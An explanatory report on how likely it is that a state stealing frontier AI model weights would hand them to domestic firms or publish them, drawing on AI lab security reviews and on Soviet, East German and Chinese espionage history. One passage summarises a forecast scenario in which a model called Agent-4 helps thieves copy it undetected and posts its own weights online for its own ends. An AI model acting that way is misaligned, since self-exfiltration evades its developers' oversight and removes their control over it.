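# Would a state pass stolen AI model weights to its own companies, and could they reach the public?

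## What would it mean for a state to steal model weights, and has it happened?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are noise. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, using an enormous body of text and practice tasks, until the predictions become useful. Everything the trained model can do, from using French grammar to finding flaws in software, depends on those weights.

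Developers spend billions of dollars to produce the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download for free. CBS News noted in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that China has embraced such models.

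An intelligence service that stole a closed model's weights might use them itself. It might also give them to a domestic AI company, which might then publish a model built from them. Below, "the owner" means the developer whose weights were stolen, and "the service" means the intelligence or military cyber organisation that stole them.

### What a copy gives the thief

Model weights are a very large file that can be copied exactly. Stolen weights are a finished product, whereas someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still needs the alloys and machinists to build it. Running the model takes suitable chips and some software, which for a big model is a real expense but a small one compared with the cost of training. The owner still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft.

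The owner does lose control of the stolen copy. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, and only some of them are contained in the weights. Training can make a model decline to explain how to culture a pathogen, and a stolen copy would still decline, though whoever holds the file can train it to stop declining. The filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs that stay on the owner's servers. A thief could therefore run stolen models without some of the safety mechanisms and without any oversight from the companies that built them, as the Israeli news site ynet says in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

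Oversight matters because it lets a developer see how its model is misused. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes hacking operations in which AI did much of the work, by operators ranging from state services to lone individuals. A developer can study misuse of its own model in such detail because the traffic passes through its servers, but it would not see the same operation run on a stolen copy.

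The company also could not switch off the stolen copy, whereas it can cut off access to models it hosts itself. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day.

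### How theft differs from distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company opens accounts with the model's owner, sends many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The practice is common enough that the US government has issued an advisory about large distillation campaigns. The company doesn't need a spy and never obtains the owner's weights. Its model is an imitation that learns only from the answers to the questions the company sent.

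A model's owner has some defences against distillation. It can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, limit what an account may ask, ban the account, or withhold the model entirely. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had no current plans to release a model it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't distil a model they can't question, but a thief inside the company's network could, in principle, still copy it. So as developers keep more of their best work in-house, the difference between what theft and distillation can obtain grows.

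A thief can also combine these methods by distilling from the stolen model, with no account that could be banned and no limit except its own chips. The result would be a derivative model, meaning any model made from another by further training, pruning (cutting out parts that contribute little), merging (blending the weights of several models) or distillation. If stolen weights ever reached the public, a derivative seems more likely to be released than the original file, because a company would have good reason to put its own name on the model and distance it from the original.

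### From theft to public use

The full path has six steps: theft, custody by the service, transfer to a company, creation of a derivative model, publication, and public use. Any one step can fail even if the others would have succeeded.

The theft may yield only part of the file. The state may also never go beyond custody, since an intelligence service can use the model for its own hacking or analysis without telling anyone it exists. Transfer can mean handing over the file, but a service could also let a company query the model on a government server, or supply training material generated by the model, and the company's engineers might never learn where it came from.

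A company that receives the weights may find that adapting a foreign model to its own chips and software isn't worth the effort, or that its own next model will be nearly as good. It may also build a model from the weights but offer it only to paying customers. Even a published model can go largely unused, because the biggest ones need more hardware than individuals own, though hosting firms can run them for others.

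Each step from theft to publication depends on the one before, so modest doubts about each step can make publication unlikely. Suppose there were a 50% chance that an intelligence service would pass stolen weights to a company, a 50% chance that the company would then build on them, and a 50% chance that it would then publish the result. One theft in eight would lead to a public model. These odds are illustrative, but they show why a high chance of theft need not mean a high chance of publication.

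One person with access can also make a model's weights public, without help from an intelligence service or a rival company. In March 2023, someone posted on a public forum the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers.

### Has it happened?

No state is confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. The incidents of 2026 do not obviously change that. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview used the model but took no weights, and the December 2026 press reports about security at the leading labs discuss theft as a possibility.

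This may offer little reassurance, because weights can be stolen without the public finding out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and an owner that does find out may stay quiet too, for fear of worrying customers and investors. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would have the law classify unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". Until developers everywhere have to disclose such incidents, the public record will mostly contain thefts that somebody chose to announce.

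The labs act as if the threat were real. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The head of Strider, a firm that tracks such espionage, told the press that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

### How well the leading labs guard their weights

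The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, which set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to withstand:

- Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insider threats.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state cyber organisations.
- Level 5 should stop most of the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

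A major power would presumably make stealing a frontier model a top priority, so level 5 is the relevant security level. The labs are far below it. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has studied both labs' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest summary.

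Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair point about method, since an outsider may miss defences or weaknesses that a company does not advertise. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* account.

But the objection helps Anthropic less than it might, because the company had already conceded that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Faisal relates that it did so in its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, one of a series assessing the dangers of its own models. Anthropic described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them. It added that no frontier developer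 met that bar and that it was investing heavily to get there. "Out of scope" means that the company does not promise to stop such an attacker, but it does not follow that one would succeed, let alone that one has.

The gap may last a while, because closing it would make it harder to improve models quickly. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

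### What forecasters expect a thief to do

The best-known account of a weight theft is fiction written as a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American developer, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. In mid-2026, China's leader decides to nationalise the country's AI research. Companies start to share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, with a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. China's leaders expect that they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, and they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

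They wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept from the public and which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. OpenBrain notices at once. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little serious damage. Meanwhile, DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently so that the model can speed up Chinese research.

No service decides whether to share the weights in this sequence, because DeepCent is already the state's own project by the time of the theft and the handover is internal. If China had several competing companies instead, the service would have to favour one or share the secret with several. The plot also lowers the risk of exposure. OpenBrain detects the theft immediately, so passing the weights on reveals little that Washington does not already know. After an undetected theft, the same step could expose the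 whole operation.

In the story, Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places. Its spies do bring home algorithmic secrets (ideas about how to train models), but these "aren't very useful" to a country without a notable project of its own. If the value of stolen material depends on who can use it, there is reason to expect a state to pass it on where a capable company exists, and to expect little transfer in most other states.

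AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a second scenario from the same group. China again steals Agent-2, and DeepCent begins fine-tuning it (training it further) for release as "Deep-1". It is unclear whether "release" means a download or a paid service. A second theft, of the far stronger Agent-4, goes undetected because Agent-4 itself helps the thieves, and DeepCent receives those weights too. Agent-4 also publishes its own weights, for its own purposes, on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models), BitTorrent and dozens of underground forums. No intelligence service or company in the scenario considers publication. Because this scenario starts from the premises of the first, their agreement that the state would pass stolen weights to a company should count as one opinion.

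One might also expect a state to keep stolen weights mainly for its military and its spies. Nobody seems to have developed this view at comparable length, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, from August 2026, suggests that the Chinese military wants American models, but it describes distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights. *AI 2027* itself offers a better argument. When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, they are most interested in its use in cyberwarfare, because it is only a little worse than the best human hackers and thousands of copies can work at once. A Chinese intelligence service would want it for the same reason.

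Code-breaking would also give a state a reason to keep a stolen model secret. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and said that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. If a stolen model could reproduce such discoveries, it would be most useful to an intelligence service whose targets did not know they needed to change their encryption. Each engineer at a domestic company who learned of the model would increase the risk that those targets found out.

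The published forecasts depict states passing stolen weights to companies, but don't explain why an intelligence service would choose that over keeping the theft secret. States have stolen technology for their industries before, and what they did with it is better evidence than any of these scenarios.

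## When have intelligence services given stolen technology to their own industries?

Intelligence services have given stolen technology to their own industries many times. In the best-documented cases, a ministry or factory had requested the item before spies stole it, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether to share it. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) traces the practice back to the sixth century, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China and the Byzantine Empire used them to build a profitable silk industry. The fullest records come from the Cold War. Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and later obtained files showing how the bloc got it anyway.

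### The Soviet shopping list

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, brought together the heads of the ministries that made weapons. Designers in 12 industries told the VPK which Western machines and documents they wanted. The VPK compiled the requests, set a price limit for each and assigned it to a collector. The collector could be the KGB (the civilian intelligence service), the GRU (military intelligence), another Soviet agency or an Eastern European ally's intelligence service.

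The main public account of this system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper that relies heavily on internal Soviet statistics. It lists no author, but in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar, suggesting that the CIA had helped produce it.

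In the mid-1970s, for instance, the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on the IBM 370, a large business computer. The entry assigned the request to the KGB and named IBM as the source. Soviet engineers modeled their own Ryad computers on the IBM machine. According to the white paper, the VPK had about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. It would pay more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the space shuttle's control system and more than 1.25 million for an American MK 46 torpedo.

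Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1970, did the KGB's share of the work. It had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad, typically posing as science attachés or trade officials, and the KGB called this group Line X. Weiss, who served on the US National Security Council staff, describes their methods in *The Farewell Dossier*. About a third of one Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

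Soviet-allied services did some of the most valuable work. William Bell, a radar specialist at the American company Hughes Aircraft, spied for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. According to the white paper, the material he supplied advanced Soviet technology by about five years. Soviet ministries estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development, and engineers based the radars of the newest Soviet fighters on those documents. Soviet chipmakers copied more openly. Their KR580IK80A processor was a modified Intel 8080A, and they kept Intel's number in the name to avoid confusion.

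Although the Soviet collectors stole to order, much of what they took was less useful or went unused. Between 1976 and 1980 they fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests, but Soviet evaluators judged only 5 to 10 percent of these to be of the highest significance for military research. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents went into research projects.

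These figures should be discounted somewhat, because Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they reported. The white paper acknowledges this but still considers the savings conservative. Its publishers wanted tighter export controls, which gave them a reason to make the theft look effective. Even by their account, new Soviet weapons were better but took about as long as before to reach the troops. Weiss cites a later estimate by Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser that the Soviet Union still trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. Copying was also getting harder. American analysts expected that duplicating a newer chip would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and then mastering the manufacturing process.

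Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T brought in, exposed the system by volunteering to French intelligence and photographing about 4,000 KGB documents. France's president told Ronald Reagan about the source in July 1981. The documents, which the French called the Farewell dossier, named more than 200 Line X officers and contained more than 100 leads on people they had recruited. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and the CIA used the Soviet shopping lists to feed doctored technology to Soviet buyers. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983.

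Weiss, who had proposed the doctoring operation, writes that Soviet technology collection crumbled and never recovered. The white paper suggests a less complete collapse. It appeared two years after France's mass expulsions of 1983 and still projected that the Soviets would satisfy more than 5,000 requests in 1981–85, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years. In either case, the damage was so severe because stealing to order requires records of who wanted what, who obtained it and how much it helped, and Vetrov had access to all of them.

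### East Germany measured the results

East Germany's intelligence service was among the Soviet Union's most successful helpers, and it also stole technology for East German factories. By the end of 1988, the science and technology arm of the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 260 full-time staff. It mostly supplied state-owned groups of factories called combines. According to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), the Stasi kept branch offices in some combines that collected suggestions from senior employees about which Western technologies to target.

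Detailed records of one order survive. On 27 November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics combine Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, then at the leading edge of electronics. The Stasi gave the application a number that identified the company and planned to fill it in 1987. But it was May 1988 when a source code-named Zelter delivered manufacturing information, followed by a chip in June, and a source code-named Joker delivered more in September. The files list the application as partly fulfilled. The computer maker Robotron also ordered and received information on the chip. The state owned both companies, so the Stasi could supply both without helping one owner against another.

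Zeiss Jena presented a working chip in 1988, but East Germany never mass-produced it. A single chip is weak evidence either way, but the Stasi left enough data for a better test.

That data is a catalogue of incoming material that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, each with a date, a source and some keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the published version of their study, used items from 1970 to 1989 to ask whether the theft had made East German industry more productive. They sorted the items by keyword into 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they also estimated total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, in both Germanies. Slightly simplified, their main equation is:

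change in g over the next three years = ρS + ηP − θg + sector effects + year effects

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a larger g means the East is further behind. S is the number of stolen items received over the previous three years per million euros of East German output. P is the difference between West and East in patent applications per million euros of output, a rough measure of each side's own research. The term in θ allows for the tendency of laggards to catch up even without theft. If ρ is negative, more theft goes with a shrinking productivity gap.

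In the 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated ρ at −0.049. The standard deviation of S, which measures its typical variation, was about 1.4. Multiplying the two gives −0.069, which implies that a sector's gap shrank by about 7 percentage points over the following three years if it received one standard deviation more stolen information. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, reports 7.3 points from the later version of the paper.

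A correlation like this could understate or overstate the benefit of theft. When a West German industry is innovating quickly, spies find more to steal just as the gap is widening, which would hide some of the benefit. The Stasi might also have sent more spies into sectors that planners already expected to catch up, which would exaggerate it. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson reran the estimate using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced where the Stasi put them. Another version relied on productive informants who stopped reporting, many presumably because they had retired or lost their jobs. The two estimates were −0.066 and −0.121, both larger in magnitude than the original but statistically indistinguishable from it.

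The version with departing informants is the less reliable of the two. If West German counterintelligence concentrated on the fastest-moving sectors, informants would have dropped out in the same sectors where the gap was growing for other reasons. But the economists also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's information, and found no overall link between the theft and productivity across them. That makes it less likely that the result merely reflects which West German industries were doing well.

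Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper put East German productivity in 1989 at roughly 35 percent of the West German level, so theft would account for about five of those 35 percentage points. It also found that electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, fell further behind despite the theft. By 1989 West German productivity in electronics was about five times East Germany's, and without the theft it would have been more than six times.

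Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. The Stasi rated only 2.8 percent of the items it graded "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Theft also helped more in sectors where East Germany was already close behind, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received.

Domestic research seems to have suffered. In the working paper, one standard deviation more stolen information was followed by about 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. The estimate is imprecise, and patents are an imperfect measure here because a company that copies a Western design has little to patent and good reason not to disclose the copying. But Glitz and Meyersson report that the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar view from the files, judging the whole effort a failure because the state put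 ever more resources into stealing technology while its own innovation declined.

The economists consider the programme a success, and on cost alone they seem to be right. A former head of Stasi foreign intelligence put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The Stasi valued the benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. Former officials supplied both figures and may have exaggerated in their old service's favour, but the gap is so large that the benefits would probably still have exceeded the budget.

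East Germany no longer existed by the time researchers could study the catalogue, so it never faced diplomatic consequences for what they found. It was also an unusual country, with a planned economy under a trade embargo. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* acknowledges those limits but suggests that stolen information may spread through industry in much the same way today in states with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

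### Unit 61398 and the Chinese aero-engine case

For China, outsiders have no equivalent of the Farewell dossier or the Stasi catalogue, and most of the public evidence comes from American prosecutors. In May 2014 they charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the People's Liberation Army, with breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. It was the first time the United States had brought such charges against state hackers. The US Department of Justice (2014) alleged that:

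- In 2010, while the reactor maker Westinghouse was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned firm, an officer stole its designs for pipes and pipe supports.
- In 2012, another officer took thousands of files from SolarWorld, a solar-panel maker, including its costs, production data and correspondence with its lawyers about a trade dispute with Chinese rivals.
- Hackers also took internal emails about a deal between the aluminium company Alcoa and a Chinese state firm.

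Much of this was commercial intelligence, useful in a negotiation or a lawsuit, rather than technology. The release describes material that "would be useful" to Chinese competitors, but does not allege that any Chinese company received it.

The strongest suggestion of a handover is that Chinese firms hired the same army unit to provide information technology services, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment. One state-owned company, which was in a trade dispute with some of the victims, allegedly paid for a "secret" database to hold intelligence about the iron and steel industries. If that is right, a company could order work from the hackers directly, without going through a body like the VPK.

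China's foreign ministry called the charges a fabrication and said that the Chinese government and military had never engaged in the cyber theft of trade secrets. It also said that China was itself a victim of American hacking and surveillance. China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The charges have never gone to trial, so no court has weighed the evidence against the officers.

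A jury heard the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said that from December 2013 Xu recruited experts at aviation companies and paid them to travel to China, supposedly to give university lectures. One target was GE Aviation's composite engine fan, which no other company had managed to duplicate, according to Fortune (2022). Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 as he tried to meet a GE employee, and Belgium extradited him to the United States.

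The jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. In November 2022, a court in Cincinnati sentenced him to 20 years in prison. China's foreign ministry dismissed this case too as a fabrication.

Prosecutors said that China wanted to replicate the fan technology, according to FLYING's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*. A separate American indictment, from October 2018, accused other Jiangsu officers and their hackers of targeting firms that made parts for a new jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a comparable one. The security firm CrowdStrike argued in 2019 that the whole Jiangsu campaign served the C919, China's first large modern airliner, and the Chinese engine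 intended for it.

The evidence linking the campaign to the C919 is mostly that the victims match the parts China needed, which is suggestive but doesn't show that any file reached a factory. When the C919 entered commercial service in 2023, it used engines from a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. If the campaign delivered engine designs, they had not yet led to a domestic substitute.

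Some hackers who work for the state also steal for themselves. HSToday reported that American prosecutors charged two men over a ten-year hacking campaign, in which they allegedly worked sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security and sometimes for their own profit. Such hackers could sell stolen technology to a company even if the intelligence service wanted to keep it secret.

### Why the United States says it does not do this

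The United States spies on foreign companies but says it doesn't pass their secrets to American ones. A presidential directive of January 2014 barred collecting foreign trade secrets to give US firms a competitive advantage, and an executive order repeated the rule in 2022. The charges against Unit 61398 came four months after the directive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) describes them as part of a broader effort to establish an international norm against commercial cyber espionage.

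The official argument is about fairness. Eric Holder, the attorney general who announced the charges, said that success in the market should depend on a company's ability to innovate, not on its government's ability to spy. A more practical reason is that it's hard to choose a recipient. An agency that stole the design of a jet engine could give it to General Electric, to its rival Pratt & Whitney, or to both. Giving it to one would be a secret subsidy, and the other would have good reason to complain or sue if it found out. Giving it to both would reveal the secret to more people whom the agency doesn't control. Many large companies also have foreign shareholders and laboratories abroad, so it isn't obvious which of them count as American.

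Spies may also dislike stealing technology for companies. Gates, who became director of the CIA in 1991, liked to recall an officer who was willing to die for his country but not for a company.

There are good reasons to doubt how clear the line is. The 2014 directive does not treat spying to uncover trade violations or sanctions-busting as giving companies an advantage, though such spying may well help them. According to press accounts that the European Parliament later collected, American eavesdropping in the 1990s revealed that the European aircraft maker Airbus was bribing Saudi officials, and American manufacturers won the contract. James Woolsey, another former CIA director, openly defended spying on European companies to catch bribery. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency had targeted Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras. American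 officials replied that they did not give such intelligence to US firms, a claim outsiders can't check. However, none of these episodes shows an American service handing a stolen design to a manufacturer.

The rule also suits a country that is ahead in technology. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when the United States was catching up, American industrial spies searched Britain for machines and for workers who could run them. Glitz and Meyersson make a similar point about West Germany. They found no evidence that it conducted industrial espionage on any meaningful scale, and it had little to gain because it had open trade and better technology than East Germany. A state's willingness to steal for its companies may depend less on its principles than on whether other countries have something those companies need.

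### The 2015 pledge

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property in order to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 countries endorsed the same principle two months later. China had denied committing such theft, so it could agree without admitting anything.

In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and to American pressure, including the charges against Unit 61398. FireEye's count includes only the break-ins it could see, so the count would also have fallen if China had moved the work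 to more careful hackers.

Other evidence suggests that commercial theft continued. CrowdStrike said it detected attacks on American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao, Xia Lei* (2017) charged three people connected to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. Prosecutors alleged that the hackers stole one victim's trade secrets between December 2015 and March 2016. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state, although private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

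A later US Department of Justice indictment accused provincial state security officers in Hainan of running a hacking campaign from 2011 to 2018 behind a front company. It alleged that much of the stolen information was valuable to Chinese companies, including material that would let them skip long and expensive research. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the September 2015 agreement. China continued to deny the accusations, and prosecutors' claims about the seven-year campaign don't show how much of the commercial theft came after the agreement. Still, the record fits a temporary drop in commercial theft, or a change in who did the hacking, better than a lasting end to it.

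The pledge was also narrowly worded. It covered only theft by computer, so it did not cover Xu Yanjun's method of recruiting people. It also applied only to theft intended to help companies, so stealing the same file for the military would not break it. A frontier model is useful to both an army and a software company, so China could describe the theft of the model's weights as ordinary spying. The clearest breach would come only if the intelligence service then gave the weights to a company.

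### How model weights differ

Transfer looks almost automatic in the Soviet and East German cases, partly because the recipients had asked for the technology. Directorate T had no reason to withhold radar documents that the aviation industry had requested and the VPK had budgeted for. A service that stole model weights at the request of a ministry or company would probably hand them over just as readily. If it stole them for its own hackers and codebreakers, no outside recipient would be expecting them, and somebody would have to argue for sharing them.

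State ownership also made sharing easier. The Stasi could supply Zeiss Jena and Robotron with the same chip, and the firms that allegedly benefited from Unit 61398 were largely state-owned. Several of China's leading AI developers are private companies that compete with one another, so a Chinese service might face a problem closer to the American one of choosing which company to help. The threat of foreign penalties could complicate the choice further, since the United States has prosecuted alleged recipients of stolen technology, such as the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and the wind-turbine maker Sinovel.

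Stolen weights would be much more immediately useful than anything taken in these cases, because they are a finished product. Soviet engineers who had the F-18 documents still had to build a radar, and the samples of the 1-megabit chip came without a factory that could mass-produce it. With weights, the long delay between theft and benefit that limited the value of so much Cold War espionage could shrink to weeks. A company would still have to learn how to train the next model itself, and the fall in East German patenting suggests that it might put less effort into doing so.

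These cases offer no good precedent for publishing stolen technology. Soviet designers put American radar technology inside fighters that foreign engineers rarely got to take apart. When outsiders could examine a product, they often recognised where its technology came from, and American analysts traced most Soviet chips to a Western original. A company that released a model built on stolen weights would let anyone, including the weights' owner, examine it in the same way. It would also give its rivals the technology that the state had stolen to help it compete, which no recipient in these cases is known to have done.

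## How closely are AI companies tied to their states' intelligence services?

The Chinese state can demand help from any AI company in the country, holds shares in some of them and buys from others. But there is no public evidence that an intelligence service has a regular channel for passing stolen technology to these companies, like the one the Soviet VPK ran for its factories. Most documented transfers go from companies to the state.

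### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may ask anyone for "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" (translation from Du and Yu, 2020, in *China Laws Portal*). Obstructing them can lead to up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

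Scholars disagree about how far China's National Intelligence Law reaches. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". Lawyers hired by the telecoms company Huawei in 2018 argued that Chinese law did not let the government order a manufacturer to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that this missed the point, because no Chinese company could rely on a court to protect it from the security services. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation, thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7 of the law, but agrees that the state has other ways to apply pressure.

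The dispute matters less here than it did for Huawei, because a company might accept a free frontier model without being compelled. The duty of secrecy is more relevant, since it would bind a company that received stolen weights, and so is the law's purpose. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, notes that the agencies are meant to support the state's economic and social interests as well as Party rule. A Chinese service that helped a company would therefore be acting within its mandate, whereas an American one would be breaking a presidential order. However, the law does not require a service to share what it steals.

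### Shareholders, party branches and the army

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. This gives the Party a direct connection to private companies, but a branch is poorly suited to handling secret material because its members are ordinary employees.

Some state shareholdings are small but carry special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said the stake had no bearing on its business abroad. The regulator mainly oversees what people can read and post, so the stake is better evidence of state control over content than of ties to intelligence services.

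Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Since 2017, Xi Jinping has chaired a commission that oversees it. Technology is meant to flow in both directions, but in AI the military mostly buys from civilians, because they are ahead. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations with two or more contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

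Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts, argued in 2021 that China's military-civil fusion strategy does not mean every Chinese technology company works for the army. In their view, the government promoted fusion so hard partly because the military and civilian sectors had stayed so separate.

China's state-owned defence companies would struggle to make good use of stolen weights. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) counted papers accepted from 2021 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tsinghua University had 643 and Huawei had 228, while an institute belonging to a state-owned missile maker had nine. Most frontier AI companies are private. An intelligence service that wanted the best Chinese engineers to work on a stolen model would have to look outside the state sector or recruit them into it.

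### What is known about each company

DeepSeek grew out of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence operations, and that procurement records for the army and its suppliers mentioned it more than 150 times. DeepSeek did not respond. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

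The procurement records prove less than the official claimed. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army unit can use its models without contacting the company. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that military and government users can run a model offline and adapt it to classified data because they hold the weights. A contract that mentions DeepSeek may be with another firm that installs the software.

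In 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a military university had tested their system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu said it had no partnership with the university and that the researchers had used the public version.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* described a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military customer data and that its employees passed on details of previously unknown software flaws. Alibaba called this "complete nonsense", and the newspaper could not verify the allegations. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba has denied being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion. Two weeks after the listing, China announced restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government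 Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

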